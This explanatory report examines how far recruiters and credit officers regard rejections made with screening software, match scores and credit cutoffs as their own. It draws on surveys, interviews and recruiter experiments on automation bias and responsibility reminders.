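# Recruiters' and credit officers' ownership of decisions made with algorithmic screening and scoring

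## Who rejects an applicant when software does the sorting

Recruiters reject job applicants on behalf of employers, and credit officers reject borrowers on behalf of lenders. Both now do much of this work with software that filters, ranks or scores applications, often before a person has read them. *Hidden Workers*, a report by Accenture and Harvard Business School's Project on Managing the Future of Work, drew on an early 2020 survey of 2,275 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, in which 63% of the employers used such a system in recruitment. Most US lending firms use software that recommends whether to make a loan, according to *Loan Officers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' description of the occupation.

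Staff who regard a rejection made with these systems as their own have more reason to check it, and to reopen it when the applicant objects. Whether they regard it that way is a separate question from whether the software is accurate or fair. *Felt responsibility* is a person's own sense of being answerable for an outcome, whatever the law or the employer says. *Ownership* means treating a decision as one's own, either in words, by claiming it, or in conduct, by checking, changing, explaining or defending it, and a person can do one without the other.

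### The people involved

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) divides hiring into five stages: designing the job, finding candidates, screening them, interviewing them and making an offer. The hiring manager, who will usually supervise the new employee, typically defines the job at the start and chooses the person at the end. The recruiter does most of the work in between, including advertising the post or approaching people directly, and doing the first sorting. Some recruiters work in the employer's human resources department and others for outside agencies. *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* (Li, Lassiter and colleagues, 2021) notes that in smaller companies the hiring manager may also do the recruiting. Large companies split the work further. *Boolean Clashes*, an opinion article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, adds sourcing specialists, talent acquisition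 managers and HR administrators to the list of people who may make a decision about one candidate.

In lending, the loan officer meets the borrower, collects the documents and explains the terms, and the underwriter evaluates whether the borrower is creditworthy. *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), from the examiners' manual of the FDIC, a US bank regulator, describes underwriting as the lender's process for deciding who should receive a loan. A credit officer has the authority to approve or refuse the loan, and in many banks is the underwriter or the underwriter's superior. These roles can overlap. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, loan officers approve some applications themselves and refer others to management, and at some small banks and credit unions they do the whole assessment without underwriting software.

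The software's vendor is also involved, and there is often more than one. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes hiring systems in which one firm supplies the program that reads résumés, another supplies the program that ranks them, and the employer chooses the settings.

### Four hundred applications for one job

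An *applicant tracking system* is software employers use to receive, store, filter and sort job applications. The basic versions only track who has applied, as *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) explains, but many also let recruiters filter out résumés that do not meet the stated requirements. In the usual process described in *Hidden Workers*, the employer enters its requirements, such as a degree or a licence, and the system removes applicants who lack them. It then ranks the rest on other attributes, such as years of experience or certain words in the résumé, and recruiters start reading from the top.

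In a hypothetical case, an employer hiring one warehouse supervisor receives 400 applications. The form includes a *knockout question*, an eligibility question that triggers automatic rejection if answered wrongly: "Do you hold a current forklift licence?" One hundred people answer no. For the other 300, the system calculates a *match score*, a number estimating how well each résumé fits the job description. The recruiter has two days to fill the vacancy. She opens the 50 applications with the highest scores, rejects 42 after reading them and passes 8 to the hiring manager for interview. She never opens the other 250. When she closes the vacancy, the system sends all 392 unsuccessful applicants the same email under her name, although nobody at the company has looked at 350 of the applications.

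When the software filtered out the 100 applicants without a licence, it only applied a condition that the hiring manager had asked for and the recruiter had typed in. Employers call such filters "kill questions". *Key findings*, part of a 2026 report on automated recruitment by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), holds that their outcome is not a "decision", since the system enforces a fixed rule and evaluates nothing about the candidate. That seems right as a description of the machine's part. The human judgement comes earlier, when someone chooses the question, and its extent depends on what the question is. An employer that asks about the right to work is applying a legal bar, but one that insists on a forklift licence on the day of application, when it could pay for the course, has made a choice. Whoever made that choice turned away 100 people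 before knowing who they were.

It is harder to say who rejected the other 250. They were not ruled unfit for the job. The vendor's model ranked them 51 to 300, the wording of the job description affected what the model was matching against, and the recruiter stopped reading at 50. An applicant ranked 60th would have been read if she had continued to 80, and might have ranked tenth in a weaker field. Li and colleagues, who interviewed recruiters and HR staff in 2020, found one who chose the threshold score partly "from a productivity point of view", looking at how many assessments had come in and how the scores were spread. The cutoff may therefore reflect how much time the staff have and have little to do with the lowest standard the job requires. The recruiter in the example decided only to stop reading, so she can truthfully say that she never decided against any of the 250.

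For the 42, a person at least opened the file and said no, but how much that counts depends on how carefully they read it. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose tool marks candidates red, amber or green. She has been trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those red rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. This may be *automation bias*, accepting a system's output without enough checking. If the invented recruiter spent ten seconds on each of the lower-scoring files among her 50, some of the 42 rejections were more like those of the unopened 250 than they appear.

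The hiring manager talks to the eight applicants, then picks one and rejects seven. Most people would readily call those seven rejections his. But he chooses among people whom the ranking and the recruiter selected, and he may not know who else applied.

### A borrower eight points short

A *credit score* is a number that ranks borrowers by estimated risk of default. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of its examiners' manual whose text dates from 2007, describes how banks obtain one. In application scoring, the bank gives points for items on the form, such as income, length of employment and home ownership, and adds them up. Or it buys a score from a credit bureau, a company that collects consumers' repayment histories from lenders. The best-known bureau scores use FICO models and rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments in the following 24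 months. They run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means lower risk. The bank then picks a *cutoff*, the score below which it will normally refuse an applicant. The FDIC expects the bank to base that choice on its appetite for risk.

Suppose a borrower applies for a car loan. The loan officer orders a credit report, which shows a score of 612, below the bank's cutoff of 620. The bank's *automated underwriting* system, software that assesses a loan application and returns a recommendation or a decision, returns a refusal. The loan officer knows from talking to the borrower that she starts a better-paid job next month. This is *soft information*, knowledge about an applicant that is hard to record as data, and the form has no field for it. Bank policy allows a credit officer to approve a loan below the cutoff if the loan officer sends up the file with a written case. This would be an *override*,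 a human decision that departs from what the score or system indicates. The loan officer does not send the file, and he tells the borrower that the system has turned her down.

More people contributed to the borrower's eight-point shortfall than she is likely to guess. Management set the cutoff at 620, modellers at a scoring company chose the weights, and another lender may have lowered her score by accident. The FDIC chapter explains that when a card issuer does not report a customer's credit limit to the bureau, the model may substitute the highest balance she has ever drawn, which can make her appear to be using more of her available credit than she is.

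Some lenders leave more room for judgement than this one. The same chapter describes banks that set cutoffs on two different scores. These banks approve applicants who pass both and reject those who fail both, but management has to set a policy for those who pass only one. The number of borrowers whose applications reach someone with a real choice therefore depends partly on how the bank arranges its scores.

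### Four questions inside one

The question of who rejected an applicant combines four questions that can have different answers: who set the rule, who could have changed the result, who feels responsible, and who is accountable for the decision.

An identifiable person may have set the cutoff of 620 in a single decision, but job requirements often accumulate over years as employers reuse old postings. In the *Hidden Workers* survey, 72% of employers said that for a new mid-skill vacancy they reused an existing posting or modified it slightly. The forklift question may have come from a manager who left long ago, in which case neither the hiring manager who inherits it nor the recruiter who switches it on has quite chosen it.

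A stricter test is whether the person could change the result. Under the ICO's version, which is useful well beyond data protection law, a human must be able to exercise real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. In the ICO's view, designing or configuring the tool does not meet this test, because it happens long before any candidate appears. By this test the recruiter had power over the 250, since nothing prevented her from opening application number 51. The loan officer could not approve the loan, but he could have referred the file to someone more senior. The credit officer could have approved the loan but never saw the file.

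Two conditions weaken that power in practice, though it remains on paper. One is a *throughput target*, a goal or pay rule based on how many applications, hires or loans a worker processes. Li and colleagues list time-to-hire among the measures employers use to judge recruiters, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that some loan officers earn commission or bonuses based on the number of loans they originate. A recruiter with a deadline gains by leaving low-ranked applications unread, but a loan officer on commission gains by getting a doubtful borrower approved, so pay may motivate his appeal to the credit officer as much as fairness does. Some bonuses also depend on how well the loans perform, which encourages caution.

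The other condition is *vendor opacity*, which means that staff cannot see how a bought product reaches its results. *Boolean Clashes* gives an example. A recruiter needs someone based in New York City for tax reasons and includes the city in her search, but the AI-driven search engine puts candidates from Hoboken, New Jersey, at the top. A few hours later the same query brings up people in the Hudson Valley. She cannot tell how each search term affected the results, as she could in an ordinary keyword search by changing one term at a time. A recruiter in her position may still have full authority to disagree with the ranking but little basis for doing so. Sharma and Molamohammadi observe that vendors, in turn, see little of how employers use their products, so the vendor that built the ranking may not know that its customer stops reading at 50.

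Neither the rule nor the power to change the result determines who feels responsible. The loan officer may be troubled because he gave the borrower the news in person, even though he could not have approved the loan. The recruiter, who could have opened any of the 250, may feel nothing about them because she knows none of their names. The reverse is equally possible. Distance from the applicant, habit and the way colleagues talk about "the system" might all affect how responsible someone feels.

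A person is *accountable* for a decision when someone else, such as a manager, a court or an applicant, can require them to justify it. People can be accountable for decisions they had little control over. The recruiter's name is on 392 emails, so a disappointed applicant will write to her, and she may be unable to say why he came 140th. Her manager, meanwhile, may only ask her why the post took six weeks to fill, in which case she answers for speed without having to justify any rejection. The employer is generally legally accountable for its hiring, but Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that it lacks the technical access it would need to examine the tools.

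### Why ownership is hard to observe

Researchers cannot watch ownership directly. They have interviews, experiments and company records, each of which catches a part of it.

Interviews record what people claim. Claiming ownership of a decision is one kind of ownership, but a recruiter who says she makes the final call has an obvious interest in that being true. Surati and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their study of 22 recruiting professionals. They worded some questions to make admitting AI use seem normal, and asked participants to reconstruct their most recent hire to limit memory errors. Even so, three participants withheld details of their work, citing company policy. Selection is also a problem, because the team wrote to 560 people and got 19 interviews that way, then found the other three through acquaintances and referrals. In Li and colleagues' study, only a few participants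 could demonstrate the software, so the researchers had to rely on what people told them and on vendors' websites.

In an experiment, a researcher can measure how long a participant spends on each résumé, which files she opens and how often her choice matches the software's advice. These measures record what participants do, so they do not depend on memory or candour. But agreement with the software is hard to interpret, because a participant who always follows the advice may have stopped thinking, or may have checked every case and found the advice sound. The applicants are also often fictitious, so no real person is denied a job or complains about the decision.

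Company records come from real decisions with real consequences. Banks have reason to keep them because the FDIC tells its examiners to expect management to review how overrides perform. A log can show that a credit officer approved a borrower with a score of 612, but not whether he did so out of conviction, to please a colleague on commission or as a favour to a good customer. The log is even less informative when there was no override, because an officer who agreed with every refusal leaves the same record as one who never looked. Similarly, a system may register that nobody opened the 250 applications, but that record contains no act to interpret.

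Felt responsibility is the hardest to measure. A researcher would have to ask a recruiter or a lender, soon after a particular rejection, how responsible she feels for it, and preferably compare people who could have overridden the software with people who could not. Few studies of these two professions do this. In most, the feeling has to be inferred from statements or behaviour, and the inference is unreliable. A recruiter may reread a résumé because she feels she owes it to the applicant, or because her manager audits a sample of her files.

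## Knockout questions and résumés nobody opens

Many recruiters insist that an applicant tracking system "doesn't reject anyone", according to *Why You Didn’t Hear Back*, a 2025 article from College Recruiter, a US job board for students and recent graduates. A recruiter who says this may be accepting responsibility, if she means that people chose the rules the software applies, or avoiding it, if she means that nobody rejected the applicants whose files she left unopened. An application can fail without being read in three ways, and the remark fits some of them better than others.

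### Three ways to fail unread

Applicants can be rejected for a wrong answer to a knockout question. The hiring manager or recruiter chooses the condition, usually permission to work in the country, a licence, a degree or a location. The recruiting team then sets the system either to send wrong answers to a person for review or to reject those applicants automatically. Vickie Marandina, vice president of human resources at a senior-living company, estimated that one question about US residence and visa sponsorship eliminated about 30% of applicants for her current technical vacancies. She gave the estimate in an interview for *Does the ATS Reject Your Resume?*, a study by Enhancv, which sells résumé-building software.

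A low match score can also end an application if the recruiting team has set the system to reject every résumé below a threshold, such as 75%. Some teams instead set a skills rule, such as rejecting anyone who lists fewer than seven of ten required skills. The employer's staff can easily explain a skills rule because they wrote all of it. With a score threshold, they choose only the number and the vendor's model does the scoring, so the person who chose 75 may not know why one applicant scored 74 and another 76. In large companies, more people take part in these decisions. A vice president of recruitment told Li and colleagues that psychologists and lawyers had to approve an assessment tool before she could get funding for it. Her team then configured it with the vendor.

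The last way applicants go unread is by being low in a long list, like the 250 unopened applicants for the warehouse job, and in this case nobody sets a cutoff. College Recruiter describes systems that show the highest-scoring applicants first by default, and recruiters who find enough candidates among the first 10 or 20 of a hundred. But the list is not always in order of score. About half of the recruiters in the Enhancv study said that applying early improves a candidate's chances, because they read applications in the order they arrive. A late applicant who goes unread at such a company does so because of when he applied, without a model having evaluated him.

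### What 25 recruiters told a résumé company

Enhancv interviewed 25 US recruiters in September and October 2025. Twenty-three said their system does not automatically reject résumés for content, formatting or design. The other two had set theirs to reject applicants with too low a match score or too little experience. According to the article's main findings, all the recruiters used knockout questions where these were present, but its closing summary puts the share relying on them at 84%.

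The sample is small, and Enhancv does not present it as nationally representative. Even if the 25 recruiters had been chosen at random, finding two automatic rejecters among them would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 26%. Enhancv also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells templates and a tailoring tool, and the article recommends both after explaining that human readers want clear, tailored résumés. The recruiters' answers may still be accurate, but this interest is a reason to look closely at how the company summarises them.

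The article states that recruiters mostly ignore match scores. Yet by its own figures, 11 of the 25 had a system that produced a score, and all 11 used it. Nine treated it as a guide while checking each candidate themselves, and two relied on it more heavily. The other 14 "either ignore the feature or don't have it available", but the count of 11 suggests that they didn't have it. WBOC's *The 75% ATS Rejection Myth Shattered*, a press release about the study, went further and described those 14 as disregarding the scores in favour of reading résumés themselves.

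The finding about the 23 recruiters concerns a setting in the software, not how many applications they read. Charkin Whitehead, who works for a large recruitment firm, said her systems don't dispose of candidates automatically and "we have to go in and do it". She also said some of her software engineering posts attract 2,000 applicants. Kelly McAvoy, who recruits for a consumer goods company, uses filters to see the strongest candidates first but said "we look through everything". But according to another account from the same industry, if the first 300 applications contain strong candidates, interviews will probably begin before anyone looks at the rest. Enhancv itself concedes that many résumés go unseen even at companies that promise to review every one.

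### The claim that software rejects 75% of résumés

The study was a response to the statistic, which job seekers constantly encounter, that tracking systems reject 75% of résumés before a human sees them. Christine Assaf, a human resources specialist, heard a speaker use it and looked for the source, but found no study or data behind it. She recounts in *your job application was rejected by a human, not a computer* (2020) that the speaker had relied on the résumé-writing service TopResume, which cited *Forbes*, which gave no source. Other articles, including one from CNBC, credited Preptel, a firm that sold help to job seekers and went out of business in August 2013.

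The statistic was still circulating a year after Preptel closed, when a Fortune advice column, *How to keep your resume from getting lost in cyberspace* (2014), told a reader that the figure "probably came from" a Preptel study. The column also passed on Preptel's tips for getting past the software, as if the firm were still in business. Assaf also found a 2012 *Wall Street Journal* article in which John Sullivan, a management professor, said that systems screen out half of résumés. She wrote to him for more information but had not heard back when she published.

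No known data support the 75% figure. Assaf calls it false for that reason, but a number without a source could still be roughly right by accident. Its plausibility depends on what counts as a rejection. If only applications that the software rejected by itself count, the recruiters' accounts make 75% look implausible as a general rate, although a single knockout question removed nearly a third of Marandina's applicants. If every unopened application counts too, the share could be very high for a vacancy with 2,000 applicants and close to zero for one with 30. Neither Assaf nor Enhancv counted unopened applications, so neither can offer a better figure.

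### Employers who know that their filters lose people

The best-known evidence that employers' systems turn away suitable people is *Hidden Workers*, a report that Harvard Business School and Accenture published in September 2021. Its surveys date from 2020, so it describes hiring before generative AI. Besides the executives, the researchers surveyed more than 8,000 people in the same three countries who were out of work or wanted more hours. Among employers, 88% said their hiring process screened out qualified candidates for high-skills jobs because they did not match the exact criteria in the job description, and 94% said the same for middle-skills jobs.

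These percentages count employers who acknowledge the problem, whether they lose one good candidate a year or hundreds, so the survey cannot show how often employers lose good candidates. The answers also don't separate applicants whom the software removed from those whom a recruiter turned down by applying the same list by hand. The report's executive summary adds that more than 90% of employers used their recruitment system to do the first filtering or ranking, which presumably refers only to the 63% of surveyed employers that had such a system.

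Readers often mistake another number from the report for a count of automated rejections. The World Economic Forum's *Automated hiring systems are ‘hiding’ candidates from recruiters* (2021) said that automated systems were stopping an estimated 27 million people in the United States from finding full-time work. In *Hidden Workers*, 27 million is the estimated number of all hidden workers. That category includes part-time workers who want longer hours, and people who would take a job in the right circumstances but are not looking for one and so have no applications for a filter to reject.

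The 88% is still striking for the question of ownership, because executives told researchers that their own criteria exclude people who could do the job. Yet the researchers found that most companies add new requirements to an existing job description without reconsidering the old ones. Most also exclude people for failing a single criterion, such as having no gaps in full-time employment, whatever their other qualifications. The researchers propose that the filters instead look for applicants who have the few skills the job depends on. They attribute the exclusion to the way hiring has evolved, not to any intention on the part of employers. That may be fair about motive, but it also lets an executive agree that the process is losing good candidates without regarding any particular loss as something she did.

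### Noticing the tool's influence and correcting it

Recruiters cannot correct for a tool's influence if they have not noticed it. For *The Artificial Recruiter*, Larsson, White and Ingram Bogusz (2024) worked with Sweden's Equality Ombudsman on a telephone survey of 10 large recruitment agencies and 100 companies with at least 100 employees. Eight of the ten agencies and 87% of the employers reported little or no use when first asked about automated decision-making and decision support in general. When then asked about particular tools and activities, seven of the ten agencies said they used AI or other automation to match people with jobs, and all ten used job platforms whose search functions can rank candidates. Among the employers, 80% used a recruitment platform such as LinkedIn Recruiter, and 26% said they filtered, sorted or scored CVs automatically.

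The researchers could not tell whether the low first answers came from ignorance or denial. Some may also reflect honest disagreement about what counts as automation, because not everyone thinks a product that sorts a list of names is making decisions. In any case, a manager who doesn't consider the product automated has little reason to ask how it orders the names.

When asked who should be responsible if such a system discriminates, 84% of the employers chose the company that uses it, and only 5% chose the supplier. The managers were answering for companies about a hypothetical case, though, and someone can firmly believe that the company is responsible while feeling no responsibility for last week's rejections. The agencies' replies about their own conduct were less assured. When Larsson and colleagues asked whether they told candidates about their use of automated tools, six of the ten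 declined to answer and three did not know. The other said it did not tell them but probably should.

The 15 recruiters and HR professionals in Li and colleagues' study all had experience with AI-enabled hiring software, and several had seen it go wrong. A senior sourcer, whose job was to find potential candidates, trained a search tool by marking profiles he liked. After he approved a number of people from Google, it showed him only more people from Google. He knew his own clicks had caused this, but he had no precise way to undo it. He kept using the tool and expected it to improve.

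A technical recruiter in the same study did more to stay in control. She declined to vote suggested candidates up or down because she did not know how her votes would affect later results, or what her colleagues would see. She wrote her own searches, often changed the order of the results and read past the software's top matches, because she had successfully hired many people who met only 75% or 80% of the stated requirements. She exercised ownership through the way she worked, but this was becoming harder because vendors were removing the manual search options she depended on.

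Both of these recruiters were looking for scarce technical staff. Li and colleagues studied companies that sorted large numbers of applicants, and found that recruiters took less part in evaluation as the scale of hiring grew. An HR analyst whose company used game-based tests said that staff rarely reviewed candidates in the bottom tiers. One talent acquisition manager did mark assessments himself. The system replaced its own score with his, and he regarded any large gap between the two as a problem. But he had 41 completed tests, few enough for one person to check. A consultant trained in workplace psychology thought that employers should not use scores from such tests as a hard cutoff, but some of the HR teams did so to cope with the number of applicants.

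The clearest claims of personal ownership come from recruiters who search for candidates. For *How Process Experts Enable and Constrain Fairness in AI-Driven Hiring*, Fernandez Cruz (2024) interviewed 42 US recruiters between October 2020 and August 2021. All worked in high-volume recruitment and used algorithmic tools, in most cases LinkedIn Recruiter, to find people to approach. Most departed from the software's recommendations when these conflicted with what they knew about the employer. One said she had done her "due diligence" on every list she sent to her manager. Another, who recruited for an outside client, said that if the client disliked a candidate, "that reflects back on me".

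Both were thinking of the manager or client who would judge their choices. The people they passed over had not applied and would never learn that anyone had considered them, so they could not complain about being left out. When recruiters corrected the software, their own judgment did not always make the result fairer, and sometimes made it worse. Some used graduation dates to guess age or took a professional headshot as a sign of "polish". A legal recruiter would not send a candidate whose profile displayed a Black Lives Matter banner to interview at a conservative law firm, however well the candidate matched the job.

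Six of the 42 recruiters kept strictly to the written requirements. One of them, at a staffing agency, said he did not know much about the firm he was recruiting for, and Fernandez Cruz found that some of the six also worked under close instructions from hiring managers. So the recruiters who felt able to correct the software seem to be those who knew enough about the job to disagree with its results and had managers who gave them discretion. This evidence comes from interviews, though, and Fernandez Cruz acknowledges that interviews cannot fully separate what recruiters say from what they do.

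### Whether people own what the system leaves unread

Assaf argues that a computer only ranks applications, by criteria a person supplied, and that a person does the rejecting. This is persuasive for knockout questions, because somebody wrote the condition and chose the setting, and Marandina could name the question and estimate how many people it removed. But the person who can explain a rule may not consider it hers. Kristin Palumbo, a senior recruiter in educational publishing, told Enhancv that if a position requires a bachelor's degree, the system automatically removes applicants without one because they don't meet the minimum qualifications. She doesn't mention who decided that the job needed a degree.

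The argument is weaker for thresholds, because a recruiter's cutoff has meaning only in terms of the vendor's score. Stan, a New York HR professional whose system does reject automatically, described such software as "basically rejecting those deemed not to be a good match", without saying who had deemed them so. One spoken sentence is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect from someone who had set a cutoff and left the scoring to the model.

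College Recruiter argues the opposite about applicants low in a long list. It says that if nobody opens an application because of where the software ranked it, the software has in effect rejected it, and the recruiter's statement that the system rejects no one is only technically true. In a later article, College Recruiter (2026) contends that recruiters who say they focus on the top matches are admitting that the AI is the main gatekeeper. Both pieces are opinion without data, but their account of the practice agrees with what recruiters have told researchers. Whether a vendor is also legally responsible for such rankings is at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit against a maker of hiring software. But the argument understates the recruiter's part in the decision, because even if the software ranked an application 300th, she chose not to read that far.

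Recruiters tend to blame the number of applications rather than the software or their own choice. Enhancv's article opens by saying that people, not systems, reject résumés, but then attributes most unread applications to the number received and recruiters' lack of time, without holding anyone responsible. Marandina said that she reads applications on a first-come, first-served basis because she doesn't have time for the rest. She prefaced this with "I hate to say it", which suggests that she was not entirely comfortable.

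Recruiters do face time pressure, but they can respond to it in different ways. Mike Goodman, a technology recruiter in San Diego, said that with about 500 applications he would probably pause the advertisement or take it down, because he wanted to be able to see them all. Stan said that with 500 or 1,000, his team would stop reviewing résumés after a few days and leave new ones unread. Goodman's approach keeps some people from applying, but it treats reading every application he receives as an obligation.

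On this evidence, recruiters come closest to claiming ownership when they make the remark about rules they can name, and to disclaiming it when they make it about people they never saw. No recruiter in these studies was asked how responsible she felt for a particular applicant whose file she had left closed. As a modest remedy, Li and colleagues suggest having someone evaluate a random sample of the candidates below the threshold. This would show a recruiter whether the scores were screening out good people. If she opens only the files the software favours, the quality of those candidates will give her no reason to doubt it.

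## Experiments that gave recruiters algorithmic advice

Recruiters say they check their software's suggestions, and experiments can test whether they do. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave professional recruiters algorithmic advice of varying accuracy on job applications. Recruiters given the more accurate of two imperfect tools spent less time on each application and made no better decisions than those given the less accurate one.

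### The task and the advice

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters, all with at least a year's experience in recruitment, through an online freelancing platform. Nearly nine in ten were based in the United States. Each worked for an hour at their own rate, about $40 on average, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. His advertisement described a consultancy that was helping a large organisation choose people to interview, so the recruiters had reason to think their choices would affect real applicants.

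The recruiters reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job, one at a time, and decided whether to invite each person to interview. They could select as many people as they liked but had to judge them on mathematical ability alone. This restriction allowed Dell'Acqua to check their decisions, because he had built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills whose participants had taken a mathematics test, and he knew who was above the threshold. The screen showed a name and buttons that opened sections of the CV, and the software recorded every click and the time spent. Recruiters also rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5.

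Dell'Acqua randomly divided the recruiters into four groups of 45 or 46. One group received no advice. The other three groups each saw a recommendation on every applicant from a tool that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and their instructions gave the tool's accuracy. The 75% and 85% tools came from algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier study. The near-perfect tool passed on the test results.

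All the recruiters judged the first four applications without advice. The advice then began, and for the next eight applications they learned after each decision whether they had been right, so they could find out how far to rely on the tool. The results come from the last 32 applications, when they no longer got this feedback. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

### Why a better tool can mean less checking

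Dell'Acqua's explanation is that checking takes effort, and a recruiter gains less from it when the tool is probably right. In his model, an applicant is either good or not, and the tool gives a score between 0 and 1. The recruiter uses the score to work out how likely the applicant is to be good. She can then follow the tool or spend a fixed amount of effort checking the application herself, which in the model always reveals whether the applicant is good. She checks only when the risk of a wrong decision outweighs the effort of checking.

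Suppose that half of all applicants are good, a correct decision is worth 1 and checking costs 0.1. If *a* stands for the tool's precision, a score of *s* means that the applicant is good with probability

s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)].

When *a* is 2, the tool on its own would be right 75% of the time, and a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the applicant is good. The recruiter checks, because her expected loss from a 20% risk of error is more than 0.1. When *a* is 3, the tool on its own would be right 87.5% of the time, and the same score means a 94% chance that the applicant is good. She now invites the applicant without checking, and about 6% of such invitations are mistakes.

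She checks 80% of all applicants with the weaker tool and 41% with the stronger one. The final decisions are 99% correct with the weaker tool and 98.4% with the stronger. The employer gets slightly worse decisions with the better tool, but the recruiter is better off because she saves so much effort.

Dell'Acqua claims only that a better tool can have this effect, and whether it does depends on the numbers. If the effort of checking were set at 0.2 in the same example, the stronger tool would lead to marginally better decisions. In this model, a recruiter who underrates the tool also benefits the employer, because she checks more often and checking never fails. Dell'Acqua assumed this perfect checking for simplicity, but the assumption matters a good deal. The recruiters in his experiment who had no advice got 28% of their decisions wrong, so their own checking was much less reliable than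 in the model.

### What the recruiters did

The figures below add Dell'Acqua's estimated effects, which adjust for the recruiters' characteristics, to the averages of the group without advice.

| Advice | Decisions correct | Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | Agreement with the advice | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | – | 20.2 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 75.4% | 7.37 | 53% | 30.2 |
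| Right about 85% of the time | 74.4% | 7.16 | 74% | 18.8 |
| Right more than 99% of the time | 84.8% | 7.84 | 85% | 18.8 |

The main result, that recruiters did better with the weaker tool, depends on the confidence-weighted measure. On that measure, the gap between the 75% and 85% tools is about a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale, which is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with further controls). In yes-or-no decisions, the gap is one percentage point, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

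The difference in time is much clearer, although it doesn't quite match the paper's title. Recruiters with the 85% tool were only 1.4 seconds faster than those with no tool, which could easily be chance. Recruiters with the 75% tool took ten seconds longer than the unaided group. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that a visibly fallible tool slowed recruiters down than that a good one made them less attentive. The slower group didn't use the extra time to open more of the file, since every group clicked about eight times per application. They may have spent it comparing the advice with what they had already read.

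Agreement rose with the tool's accuracy, but the 53% figure is puzzling. A recruiter who is right 72% of the time, never sees the advice, and makes mistakes unrelated to the tool's would still agree with a tool that is right 75% of the time in about 61% of cases. The percentages are therefore more reliable for ranking the groups than for measuring how much each deferred.

The benefit of the weaker tool appeared mainly among the 72% of recruiters who said they had considerable experience. They gained less than the others from the near-perfect tool because they were more willing to depart from it. Recruiters as a whole overruled about 15% of that tool's recommendations, although their instructions said it was almost always correct and they could have earned a larger bonus by accepting them all. Recruiters who overrule the software are acting as owners of the decision, but in this experiment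 they mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones.

### The case for removing the recruiter

In the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Jason Collins (2024) objects to the lesson people have drawn from the experiment. He quotes Ethan Mollick, who wrote in his book *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI were lazy and careless and made worse decisions than recruiters with poor AI or none. The paper's figures don't support the claim that they did worse than recruiters with no AI. Recruiters with the 85% tool were right slightly more often than unaided recruiters, although that difference may also be due to chance.

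Collins's main point is about how the recruiters compared with the tools alone, which the retelling leaves out. The 85% tool would have been right 85% of the time on its own, but recruiters using it were right about 74% of the time. Recruiters with the 75% tool were right about 75% of the time, so their corrections and mistakes cancelled out. He concludes that for simple prediction tasks like this one, employers should remove the recruiters instead of trying to keep them alert.

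The accuracy results from this task support his view, but the task suited the software unusually well because it involved one measurable trait and the experimenter had the answers. An employer choosing a warehouse supervisor has no test result to show that the tool is right 85% of the time, or that it is wrong about one kind of applicant in particular. The comparison also treats every correct decision as equally good, whoever made it. An applicant who wants someone to reconsider her case needs a recruiter for that, and accuracy scores don't measure this use.

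Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. Apart from the percentages, the instructions for the two imperfect tools differed only in phrases such as "very well" versus "well" and "a few mistakes" versus "some mistakes". Nobody can tell which words affected the recruiters. Collins is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

### What effort reveals about responsibility

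Dell'Acqua's model explains the shorter times of recruiters with the 85% tool without assuming that they felt less responsible. In the model, a recruiter wants the right answer but dislikes effort, so she checks less when checking becomes less useful. A conscientious person might do the same. The ten extra seconds that recruiters with the 75% tool spent are also unclear evidence of a sense of duty, since the bonus or confusion could explain them equally well.

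Dell'Acqua's closing questionnaire asked recruiters to rate the statement "I felt personally responsible for candidates' callback decisions" on a seven-point scale. The paper doesn't report their ratings. If the ratings fell as the tools improved, that would support the idea that good advice weakens ownership. Level ratings despite a fall in time spent would suggest that recruiters can hand over the work and still feel answerable for it.

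The setting also limits what can be inferred about working recruiters. A freelancer hired for an hour, who never meets the applicants or the hiring manager, may feel less attached to a decision than a recruiter who will see the new employee at work. The freelancer also has no backlog of applications.

### Telling people that they are responsible

An employer worried about careless checking might remind staff that the decision is theirs. *Check the box!* (2023), an experiment at the University of Graz in Austria, tested such a reminder. Its 93 participants were mostly psychology students. Their average age was 23, and only ten had any human resources experience. The researchers asked them to imagine they were HR professionals and fill two posts, head of a marketing department and manager of a psychosocial facility. They had up to ten minutes per post to choose and rank five of ten applicants.

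A dashboard rated the applicants' suitability, and the researchers had planted three mistakes in each set. The dashboard overrated two people who did not meet an essential requirement, and underrated a third because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the individual profiles from the overview, so the researchers used clicks on the profiles and time spent there to measure how much participants checked.

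One group read only a description of the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. A third group read that applicants have a right under data protection law not to be subject to purely automated decisions, so participants had to verify the dashboard's assessment. They also read, "You are responsible for the selection decision." This third group expected to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards, so the instruction tested accountability as much as responsibility.

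The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. In the first task, participants who received it opened about 15 pages of detailed information on average, compared with 8 in the group given the basic description. In the second task, they opened more of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. The reminder of responsibility made no significant difference to time spent, clicks or pages opened in either task.

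Neither instruction significantly improved the choices. All three groups picked more than four of the five best applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. Each group had only about 30 people, too few to rule out a small benefit. Participants who checked more tended to choose better, but this may be because more diligent people do both. The warned participants rated their own decisions more highly than the group with the basic description did, although they were no more accurate.

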